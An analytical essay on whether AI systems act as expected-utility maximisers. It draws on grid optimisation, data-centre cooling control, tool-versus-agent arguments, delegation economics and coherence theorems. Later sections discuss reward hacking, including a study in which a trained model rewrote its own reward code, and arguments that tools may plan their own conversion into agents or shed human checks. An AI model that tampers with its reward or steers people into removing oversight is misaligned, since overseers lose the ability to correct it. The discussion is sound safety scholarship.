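When a study costs more than 1,000, nobody does one and the forecast is worthless. As the cost falls from 1,000 to about 333, the forecast becomes more valuable, so prediction and judgement are complements. Below 333, the authority would do studies even without a forecast, and cheaper judgement makes the forecast slightly less valuable, so the two are substitutes. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb summarize the relationship by saying that the two are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult.

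With many possible states, they find that the effect of better prediction on judgement depends a great deal on whether it makes automation possible. A person who waits for the forecast has to judge only the situation that has come up, but a machine that acts alone must be given the payoffs in advance for every situation in which it might take the risky action. The authority can do that work once and use it over thousands of nights. Some situations are so rare that nobody will have thought about them, and it makes sense to have the machine default to the safe action in those.

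### Electricity markets

Grid operators have been adding considerations to an optimiser for decades. Every day they solve the unit commitment problem, choosing which power stations to switch on and for which hours. Suppose one plant costs 5,000 to start and 2,000 an hour to run, and another with the same output costs 500 to start and 6,000 an hour to run. The second plant is cheaper for one hour, at 6,500 against 7,000, but the first is cheaper for two, at 9,000 against 12,500, so the choice for one hour depends on whether the power is also needed in the hours around it.

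PJM runs the wholesale electricity market across much of the eastern United States. *A Mixed Integer Programming Solution for Market Clearing and Reliability Analysis*, by Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott, engineers at PJM and its supplier AREVA, describes the program PJM uses. For the day-ahead market, the program makes a plan that minimises the combined cost of energy, starting plants, and various trades and bids. The plan has to meet demand, keep some plants in reserve, and keep power lines within their limits even if another part of the network fails. It must also respect each plant's own limits, such as how fast it can change its output, how long it must stay on once started, and how many times a week it can start.

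Until the early 2000s, most US operators used Lagrangian relaxation. This method replaces the constraints that link the plants, such as meeting total demand, with penalties in the objective. The program can then plan each plant separately, adjusting the penalties until the plans fit together reasonably well. *Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2022) notes that this approach handles large systems better than dynamic programming. But planning plants separately fails for dams along the same river, because the water available to one depends on what the others release. It also works poorly for combined-cycle plants, in which waste heat from gas turbines drives a steam turbine. Adding even a simple constraint could take a lot of research.

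Mixed-integer programming (MIP) keeps everything in one problem. Some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 for a plant that is on and 0 for one that is off. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives a limit on how good any real plan could be. It then tightens the problem and searches for real plans until the best one found is close to that limit. The operator then knows that no plan can beat the one found by more than the remaining gap.

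Engineers knew about mixed-integer programming (MIP) long before they could use it. Eldridge and O'Neill (2018), in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*, quote a 1989 industry report that calls it "theoretically complicated and computationally cumbersome". According to a staff report by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2011), which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, engineers had earlier abandoned MIP because it generally couldn't find a good solution in the time available. PJM tested it again after better results were presented at a conference in 1999.

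The solvers had become much faster. On a small test problem with 17 plants, version 3.0 of a commercial solver called CPLEX took 1,687 seconds, and version 6.5 took 98 seconds on the same computer. Streiffert and colleagues then tried later versions on a market with 593 plants over 48 hours. Version 9.0 got within 0.1% of the limit in under seven minutes, which version 7.1 failed to do in half an hour. PJM put the new program into use in August 2004.

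To add a constraint, the engineers now mostly just had to write it down. The old program had limited how fast a plant could change its output only during startup. The new one enforced the limit in every hour, and it ran faster with the limit than without it, because extra constraints can help the solver rule out bad plans. The engineers could also represent many more transmission limits, and they were already building models of combined-cycle plants and linked dams.

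#### How much it saved

On one day-ahead problem, the old method and MIP produced total costs within about 0.02% of each other. On a week-long reliability problem, the old method stopped improving at about $119 million, while MIP found a plan that cost $100 million. Streiffert and colleagues say the results for such problems are usually much closer.

The reported annual savings are still substantial, because PJM's market is so large. PJM estimated $56 million before the launch, and PJM's Andrew Ott gave a figure of $90 million in 2010, according to Eldridge and O'Neill. FERC estimates that PJM's later use of MIP in its real-time market saves $100 million a year. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, also uses MIP. In *MISO Unlocks Billions in Savings Through the Application of Operations Research*, Carlson, Chen and colleagues (2012) estimate that its region saved between $2.1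 billion and $3.0 billion from 2007 to 2010, though that figure covers all the changes that came with the new markets, including the solver.

These are mostly the operators' own estimates, and each depends on a guess about what the old system would have cost. Some estimates look too high. *High Dimensional Three-Periods Locally Ideal MIP Formulations for the UC Problem* (2020) repeats an estimate that the switch to MIP saves the United States $5 billion a year. That is more than fifty times PJM's figure of $90 million, which is hard to reconcile with PJM being the largest US market.

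#### Was it prediction?

The electricity case supports only part of the argument. Operators began to weigh more considerations because solvers got faster, and better forecasts had little to do with it. The usual program has long planned for a single demand forecast and relied on reserve plants in case that forecast is wrong.

Better forecasts may make more considerations worth weighing. The agenda for FERC's June 2023 software conference (FERC, 2023) lists a talk by engineers from ISO New England, that region's grid operator, on using live weather forecasts to estimate the probability of a transmission failure. An operator with such an estimate could pay for extra reserves on stormy days and save the money on calm ones, much as the road authority does with wash-off. But a program that plans for several possible futures at once has to solve a much larger problem, and researchers are still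 looking for faster ways to do it, for example in *A Hybrid Decomposition Approach for Stochastic Unit Commitment with Combined-Cycle Generators* (2026).

Adding a consideration can also be expensive. ISO New England created a day-ahead market for reserves and related services, which cost more than $900 million in its first year, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026). In September 2026 FERC approved changes that the operator expects will save about $23 million a year. The $900 million paid for services the grid may well need, but customers pay for them whether or not the operator has judged correctly how much reserve is worth having.

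### Simple rules and scarce data

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules can beat complex models, particularly when data are scarce. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared several methods on 20 data sets. Each method had to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. One method, called "take the best", checks the most reliable clue first and stops as soon as a clue favours one of the two. Another, multiple regression, weighs all the clues together.

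Regression got 77% right on the data used to fit it, against 75% for a simpler rule called take the best. On new data, regression got 68% right and take the best got 71%, even though take the best used only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. Regression did worse on new data because its weights were partly fitted to accidents in the original sample.

Gigerenzer often cites a similar result from finance. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, found that none of 14 optimising methods consistently beat dividing the money equally among the available assets. They estimated that, with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division.

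The road authority would run into the same trouble. Suppose it sorts records from 80 nights by three yes-or-no factors, such as wind, cloud and recent rain. Each of the eight groups then contains about ten nights. If the true chance of ice in one group is 0.3, there is a 15% probability that at most one of its ten nights was icy. The authority would then estimate the chance at 0.1 or lower and leave the road untreated when it should grit. Each further factor would halve the number of nights in each group.

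Better prediction still makes it worth weighing more considerations, but adding one that depends on a badly estimated number can make decisions worse. The benefit should therefore be greatest where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, as they are for a grid operator that clears its market every day. Engineers can also pull uncertain weights towards zero or towards each other, which gives a complex model some of the robustness of a simple one.

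### Things nobody listed

Another objection concerns the number of things that might matter. The frame problem began in AI as a difficulty in logic, because a program that describes what an action changes must also represent everything the action does not change. Philosophers widened it into the question of how any reasoner can tell what is relevant without first checking everything.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that no computer could evaluate a realistic utility function. He starts with an ordinary purchase, where a buyer might care about price, safety, sustainability, beauty, reliability, bulk and supporting a particular shop, and could extend the list indefinitely. Even with only 24 criteria, the buyer would have to score each option on every criterion, decide how much each one counts, and allow for cases where they don't simply add up. If the relevant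 facts also interact, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially, and 24 yes-or-no facts already have nearly 17 million combinations.

Large numbers of combinations are less of an obstacle than this suggests. Eldridge and O'Neill's test problem, modelled on the PJM electricity market, has 24,264 on-or-off variables, yet a solver can get provably close to the best plan while checking only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Heylighen accepts that such programs work in restricted settings but claims they rarely make better decisions than an experienced person, which is hard to believe for a market with more than a thousand power stations.

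His point about the list itself is stronger. PJM's engineers could easily add a constraint once somebody had thought of it, but the solver could not detect that one was missing. Nobody can finish the list for a problem in the open world. Adding the next item can still be worthwhile, since the road authority saves money by predicting wash-off even if it has never considered how salt affects roadside trees.

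Heylighen also thinks that large language models partly avoid the problem, because they pick up a sense of what is relevant from human writing. If he is right, a system built on such a model could weigh considerations that no engineer wrote down, and its engineers would find it harder to say what it was weighing.

### One scale for everything

A weighted sum requires crashes, delays and dead fish to be measured in the same unit. The computer scientist Richard Sutton goes further with his "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) builds on this and argues that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce most of the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness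 would have to learn to see, handle dishes, and even persuade children to make less mess.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot might equally well get rid of the dishes, the pets and the family, so its designers would have to tell it beforehand what it must not do. He accepts that they could write these limits into the reward, but then a person would have supplied the knowledge, and someone would have to check it again when the family bought a parakeet. He thinks real rewards nearly always have several conflicting dimensions, and that the way to settle those conflicts usually comes from outside the system.

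Much of this is compatible with using a single scale. Glukhov's robot shows that one badly chosen number is dangerous, and that people have to supply the trade-offs, as the road authority did when it chose 1,500 for the river. But a suitable number may not always exist. One of the axioms behind expected utility is that a person can compare any two outcomes. Someone who can't say whether losing a rare fish is better than, worse than, or exactly as bad as breaking a leg doesn't satisfy it. A designer can still enter a number, but it will express a preference that the person doesn't have. Some proposals for limiting optimisers therefore leave such outcomes unranked.

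A simple reward also can't express some preferences. Suppose the council wants to treat two villages alike, so it will accept gritting both access roads or neither. If the program scores each road separately and adds the scores, no choice of numbers makes both acceptable plans better than both unacceptable ones. Each pair of plans includes the same four scores, for gritting and not gritting each road, so the two pairs have the same total. The engineer needs to add a penalty for unequal treatment, which depends on both roads at once.

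David Abel and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state and what happens next. Adding more information to the state can solve some of these cases, but it makes the problem larger.

### Checking the decisions

A fixed rule is also easier to predict and audit. If the council's rule is to grit whenever the probability of ice is above 0.2, a resident can look up the evening's forecast and know whether a lorry should come. Once the council adds a term for the river, she also needs the wash-off forecast and the figure of 1,500. With twenty terms and forty roads sharing a few lorries, she would need to run the program to find out.

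Power companies have this problem with unit commitment. SEMO, which operates the electricity market for the island of Ireland, notes in *Solver Choice in the SEM* that people largely see unit commitment software as a "black box". Power companies have good reason to care how it works, because plans with nearly the same total cost can pay them very different amounts. Eldridge and O'Neill compared 50 near-optimal plans for their test market with the best plan. Under the usual method of setting prices, the choice of plan shifted an average of 4.5% of the system's total cost between participants, and in one case 18%. The objective counts only the total cost, so these plans score almost the same, but a generator could lose a great deal of money depending on which one is chosen. A different pricing method cut the average shift to 0.19%.

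Rules lose some of this advantage as they accumulate, as engineers found when they tried to change TCAS's rules. MIP's optimality gap shows auditors how far a plan could be from the best one, which many rulebooks can't do. But it measures that distance only against the objective and constraints the operator entered, and a person asked to approve tomorrow's plan for a thousand power stations can't check much of it by reading.

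## Why do people hand over the decision and not only the calculation?

If an official must approve a program's plan every evening but can't check much of it, the approval mostly adds delay. Sooner or later someone will suggest letting the program carry out the plan itself. This takes little engineering, because the program already works out which actions to take.

### Tool use and agent use

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 critique of a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Both begin by calculating which action would score best. A tool then shows a person that action, its likely effects and other high-scoring options, while an agent carries the action out. Where the calculation is a separate step, programmers can switch a program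 between the two by changing only what happens after it.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. The program's scoring doesn't reward it for getting the driver to follow the route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to mislead anyone. He thought far more capable AI could work the same way, and would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

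People can hand over the calculation and keep the decision only if the two are separate. A planner that scores 15 trajectories can display all 15, but a trained policy that turns camera images directly into steering may have no scored alternatives to show.

The person's approval also has to be a real check. Pilots fly the manoeuvres that ACAS X advises, so it is formally a tool, but they have only seconds to respond and their procedures tell them to comply. Even Google Maps, which only gives directions, affects the world. The writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow it and its sister app Waze that they change traffic patterns, possibly making some areas worse to drive in.

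### The slowest step

Gwern argues that agents will tend to replace tools, partly for economic reasons. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a human check takes a share s of the original time, and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

times faster. However large k gets, this can't exceed 1/s. When the check takes half the time, automating everything else can at most double the speed.

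Suppose a program takes 30 minutes to produce a plan and an official takes another 30 to check it.

| Time to calculate | Total with the check | Total without the check | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 times |
| 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times |
| 1 minute | 31 minutes | 1 minute | 31 times |

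The official is as quick and careful in the last row as in the first, but the incentive to decide without her is much stronger. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't.

The pressure to hand over the decision is strongest when delay would make it worse. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes can't wake its wearer for permission each time. But delay often doesn't matter. A road authority that has the whole evening to decide can spend half an hour on a check without harm. An organisation with too many decisions for one official can also hire more officials, which lets it make more decisions but doesn't shorten the wait for each.

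Human checks can also add errors. Suppose a program gets 200 of every 10,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches half of these mistakes but wrongly overrules 0.5% of the good decisions, which adds 49 new mistakes. The review lowers the total from 200 to 149. If a better program makes 50 mistakes, the same reviewer corrects 25 and adds about 50, which raises the total from 50 to about 75.

Gwern finds this pattern in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

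But a count of mistakes weights them all equally, and the 25 that the reviewer catches might include one that would have bankrupted the company. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour. Gwern doesn't find this surprising, because a firm in that business can't keep many people in its trading process and stay profitable, and the few it has may struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

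### Google's data centres

Google first used software to recommend settings for its data center cooling systems, then let the software control them directly, and it published its reasons. The pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove heat from the servers affect one another in complicated ways, and engineers can't write a rule for every combination of weather and load.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the recommendation system that Google built with DeepMind, its AI company. Engineers trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid settings that would break operating limits.

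In a live test, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Evans and Gao report that this reduced total overhead (the energy used for anything other than computing) by 15%, which would lower a building's PUE from 1.20 to 1.17.

Operators vetted these recommendations and made the changes themselves. In doing so they learned, for instance, that it could be better to spread the cooling over more machines instead of fewer. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The operators were therefore asking for the new system themselves, although it would remove the need for their approval.

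#### Direct control

Google then let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads the sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one that would use the least energy within the safety constraints.

When direct control began, the cooling systems used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had historically, and nine months later they used about 30% less. The 40% figure for the recommendations was a different measure from a different test, so it doesn't show that direct control did worse. The 12% and 30% figures come from the company's own posts, and a comparison with past performance can't fully separate the controller's effect from other changes at the sites.

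Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The system discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence. It checks the rest against the operators' limits, and the data centre's local control system checks them again before acting. If the AI breaks a constraint, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, from which ordinary rules can take over. Operators can also override the AI at any time. Google kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it could have, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

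#### Later trials

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar system at two sites outside Google: a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the new controller alternated with the existing rule-based one, usually a day at a time. They then compared the two over hours with similar temperatures and cooling demand. The new controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as often as the old one. These savings are smaller than Google's, but they come from a much better comparison.

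Every five minutes, the controller evaluated about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. It threw out those it predicted would break a limit, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. The plant accepted its instructions only after an operator had switched AI control on. If the AI broke a limit by too much, or found no permitted action, the old rules took over until the operator switched AI control on again.

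The limits sometimes caused this. The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list in advance everything that would make one unacceptable. Their list grew to 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the results, and some conflicted so badly that no action satisfied them all. Others ruled out things the old controller did routinely. To hand over the decision, the managers had to turn their case-by-case judgements into precise rules and correct the ones that turned out wrong.

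*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes these trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence doesn't rule out predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's. Either reinforcement learning or predictive control would make the system an optimiser. Outside Google, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of 14% to 21% over 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with no breach of safety or operating limits.

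### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that a system that can act will become more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. For example, a gritting program that sometimes leaves an icy road untreated learns the consequences of doing so.

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues built controllers for the fans and water valves that cool Google's servers. They trained the same kind of predictive model on different data sets, then let each resulting controller run a large server floor for about a day. The costs below combine fan power and water use, at times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

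| Data used to train the model | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of deliberate experiments | 110 |
| A week of records from the existing controllers | 118 |
| Three hours of control without experiments | 140 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of experiments, yet it produced a worse controller. The existing controllers held the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water, so a model could learn that pattern without learning what the valves did. Luo and colleagues' early models also often predicted energy use from the conditions alone, without using the settings. The team eventually trained only on data from periods when the AI was in control and trying different settings, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

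The last row of the table weakens the result's support for Gwern's argument. In those three hours, the controller chose whatever looked best given what it had learned so far, and never experimented. It had as much freedom to act as the controller that experimented, but its data produced the worst of the three models. Lazic and colleagues found that this model was more expensive than the others at every combination of water temperature and server load they compared, so its warmer cooling water doesn't explain the gap.

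Experimenting helped, and people can do that without giving up control. Engineers could vary the fans for three supervised hours, train a model on the results, and then use the model only for recommendations. But equipment gets dirty and sensors drift, so a model needs fresh experiments from time to time. The convenient solution is to let the system run them itself, and Luo and colleagues' controller used about 5% of its decisions for this.

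Gwern also uses "action" much more broadly, to include a neural network's choices about which parts of an image to process, how long to compute, or which examples to train on. Choices like these often improve the network's results, but hardly any of them require permission to act in the outside world. A company could let a system choose its own training examples and still have a person approve every order it places.

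Gwern adds a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. This assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, and it may have to make some harmful mistakes to learn that.

### A plan to make the tool an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* suggests that people may also hand over the decision because the tool's own plan leads them to. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be faster and more capable than any of the staff. For almost any goal, the highest-scoring plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a by-product, or the plan could have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

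One reader of the post objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells, and thought a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would do only that thing. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't restrict what the plan contains. Another reader suggested that the danger begins only when a system can represent changes to itself, which a route planner can't. Armstrong agreed that his case was a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalises.

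The argument is strongest for a planner that can consider every possible use of its owner's resources. Google's cooling software searched only over temperatures and pump speeds, so it could not have produced a proposal for more autonomy. The operators came up with that idea themselves. One of Armstrong's readers asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time, which is closer to what happened at Google.

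### When delegation pays

Economists have studied a more general version of this choice since the 1970s, often with managers and employees in mind. A principal, who wants something done, must decide whether to let a better-informed agent choose how to do it. Delegating uses the agent's knowledge, but the agent may want something slightly different.

Suppose the road authority knows only that ice forms on 25% of nights, so it grits every night, at a cost of 2,000 a night. A contractor's system can calculate the probability of ice for each night, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. The true cost of ice on an untreated road is still 10,000, but the contractor may have programmed the system with a lower figure.

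| Cost of ice in the system's objective | The system grits when the probability is above | Authority's average cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1,600 |
| 6,667 | 0.3 | 1,700 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 or less | Never | 2,500 |

The authority gains from delegating as long as the system sets the cost of ice at more than half its true value. Below that, the authority would do better to grit every night.

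Better prediction can make it sensible to hand decisions to a system whose objective is quite inaccurate. With a perfect forecast, any system that puts the cost of ice above 2,000 will grit on exactly the nights when ice forms, and the average cost falls to 500. A system that puts it at 3,000 would therefore be an excellent choice, though it would be a bad one with the uncertain forecast. But no forecast helps if the objective leaves out crashes, because the system never grits. The authority also has to know roughly what the system's objective is, which is easier with a cost table than with a trained network.

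The authority could instead ask for the forecast and make the decision itself. If the contractor reports its forecasts honestly, this costs 1,600 a night plus the cost of the time spent deciding. Delegating to the system with a threshold of 0.3 costs 1,700 a night, so delegation is better if that time costs more than 100 a night. Asking is less useful if the contractor distorts its forecasts to get the decision it wants. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a principal does better to delegate than to rely on a biased adviser's reports, as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with the principal's uncertainty.

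### Do agents have to win?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that autonomous systems with long-term goals will come to dominate. They argue that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to improve very long-range planning much, and that AI would help most with shorter tasks that have clear results, such as writing software or analysing data. People who direct many such systems could then compete successfully with an AI that pursues its own long-term plans.

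This conflicts with Gwern's point about speed less than it first appears to. People hand over the cooling of a data centre because it needs a decision every five minutes, and it doesn't require a ten-year strategy. Companies could automate millions of short-term decisions while managers keep control of the long-term ones. Barak and Edelman's case is weaker if AI systems keep improving at long projects, since people would then have the same reasons to hand those over.

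Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can meet most needs with a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task. For a new bridge, one service might propose designs, another might test them and a third might estimate costs, and people would choose among the results. Developing new services can itself be a service, so the collection could become extremely capable without any part having an open-ended goal.

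Google's cooling controller is a service of this kind. It acts without approval, but it can change only a fixed list of settings within fixed limits, and it starts a new calculation every five minutes. So an organisation can accept Gwern's economic argument and still keep its systems narrow. But someone has to coordinate all the services. If people do that, they become the slowest step, which makes it tempting to automate the coordination as well.

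The law also affects how much people hand over. Suppose a human check costs $5 per decision and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of $100,000 in damage, so it prevents $10 in expected damage. A company that must pay for all the damage will keep the check. If the company must pay for only 40% of the damage, the check saves it $4 but still costs $5, so it gains by dropping the check even though society loses.

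Regulators can require human oversight. The European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene. Such a rule can't ensure that these people have enough time or knowledge to find mistakes. Regulators can also make it easier to hand over decisions, as they did by approving insulin pumps that adjust doses automatically. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

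## Are trained AI systems, such as language-model agents, expected-utility maximisers?

An engineer can point to the part of Google's cooling controller that compares the possible settings. A language-model agent (a language model that has tools and carries out tasks of many steps) has no such labelled part. It has a network of billions of learned numbers that produces text piece by piece. People still call such agents maximisers, and they can mean three different things by it:

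- Developers trained the system to earn a high expected reward.
- An observer can describe the system's behaviour with a utility function, as if it always chose the action with the highest expected utility.
- The system calculates expected utilities and acts on the result, which makes it an explicit maximiser.

Even in the gritting example, a system can have some of these properties without the others. The written rule "grit when the probability of ice is above 0.2" was not trained and doesn't calculate costs, but it leads to the same choices as minimising expected cost at the original prices. A planner that uses an engineer's prices is an explicit maximiser, though it has never received a reward. A trained policy may contain only the threshold, even if it received a great deal of reward in training.

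### What reward does to a network

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, with rewards from human raters, other models or automatic tests.

Suppose a tiny network has one adjustable number, θ, for nights like tonight, and grits with probability p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5. The network grits, and the trainer gives it a reward of 1. A simple learning algorithm then increases θ by

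learning rate × reward × (1 − p).

With a learning rate of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of gritting rises to 0.62. If the reward had been 0, θ would not have changed.

The reward only sets the size of the adjustment. The network never receives it as an input and doesn't have to predict it. After training, the developers can delete the code that calculates the reward, and the policy will grit as before. So a high reward in training doesn't imply that the network calculates expected reward.

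Training a network with reward doesn't imply that the network aims at reward. Suppose a gritting lorry's policy is rewarded when a sensor in the road detects salt. Training could produce a policy that aims to treat icy roads, or one that aims to set off the sensor. If gritting the road is the only way to set off the sensor during training, both policies earn the same reward, so reward doesn't favour either. They would behave differently only if the lorry got a chance to tip a bag of salt straight onto the sensor.

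Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, which in the lorry example would include the bag of salt. But the proofs assume that the algorithm keeps trying every action in every situation, which no real lorry does. Selecting for something also doesn't always produce a system that aims at it. For example, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but many people use contraception to avoid having children.

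Trained agents may still come to aim at reward. A language model is trained on a lot of text about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already produce reasoning about how to get a high grade, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Training on thousands of unrelated tasks may also lead agents to aim at reward, because being graded is one of the few things those tasks have in common.

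In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant cheating. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, and it rewrote that code in well under 1% of trials. Even training that encouraged cheating rarely led the model to seek the reward itself.

An agent can also compare options while it works. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, and a language-model agent may list three plans in its written reasoning and choose the one that looks least risky. The language-model agent is then a loose kind of optimiser, but it may weigh risk differently on the next task, and its written reasoning may not show what determined the choice.

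### Every behaviour maximises something

It is easy to describe a system with a utility function, because one exists for any behaviour at all. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives the recipe. Take any policy, and let h be everything that has happened so far. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function gives 1 for each step that follows a particular policy and 0 for any other step. That policy scores 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it scores less. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises the utility function built this way from its own behaviour. Over ten steps it scores 10, while a robot that stops twitching for one step to pick up a cup scores 9.

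The twitching robot might be intelligent in some sense. Shah imagines one that has an accurate model of the world but doesn't use it to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build it. But if a utility function fits this robot too, then fitting a utility function to a system can't show that the system pursues goals.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between utility and goals. A utility function is informative when it is a shorter way to predict behaviour than listing the behaviour. The twitching robot's function is just a list of its twitches. We can use the road authority's two figures, 2,000 and 10,000, to predict what its planner will do at every probability of ice, and how that will change if the price of gritting rises to 3,000. By this standard, a utility function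 is a useful description of a system if it is fairly simple and still predicts behaviour in situations that weren't used to construct it.

### The coherence argument

According to a well-known argument, any sufficiently capable AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, however its developers train it. The argument starts from a theorem about preferences between prospects, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Saying that a machine "prefers A to B" can mean that it would choose A if it could have either.

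An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if, and only if, its preferences satisfy four axioms:

| Axiom | In plain words | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly as good as each other | Can't rank losing a rare fish against breaking a leg |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
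| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C beats B when A is likely enough, and loses to B when C is likely enough | Likes free pennies, but refuses one at any risk of death, however small |
| Independence | If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of something else | Prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 |

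In the last example, the second pair of gambles is the first pair with an added 75% chance of getting nothing in each. Many people choose this way.

The next step in the argument is that an agent that breaks an axiom can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent owns A. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap an item for one it prefers.

1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a payment of 1. The agent prefers C, so it accepts.
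2. The trader offers B for C and another 1. The agent accepts.
3. The trader offers A for B and another 1. The agent accepts.

The agent again owns A but is 3 poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle as often as he likes, and a hundred rounds would cost the agent 300. Philosophers call this a money pump.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the whole argument and attributes its main ideas to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI. The first premise is that an agent that breaks any of the axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. The second is that advanced AI won't be open to such losses, because people will work hard to make it competent. If both were true, advanced AI would satisfy the axioms and act as if it maximises expected utility. Bales adds a third premise, that knowing this would help us predict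 what the AI does, but he rejects all three.

### Incomplete preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about trades or losses. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviews the other results that people cite and finds that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. For example, "Dutch book" arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit, but only from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, and they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding needless losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

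The argument therefore needs a money pump for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails. An agent with incomplete preferences has what he calls a preferential gap between some options, meaning that it prefers neither but doesn't find them equally good. Suppose a council can't choose between saving a rare fish and repairing the village hall. If it found the two equally good, adding a little cash to the fish option would make it prefer that option. If it still can't choose after the cash is added, it has a preferential gap.

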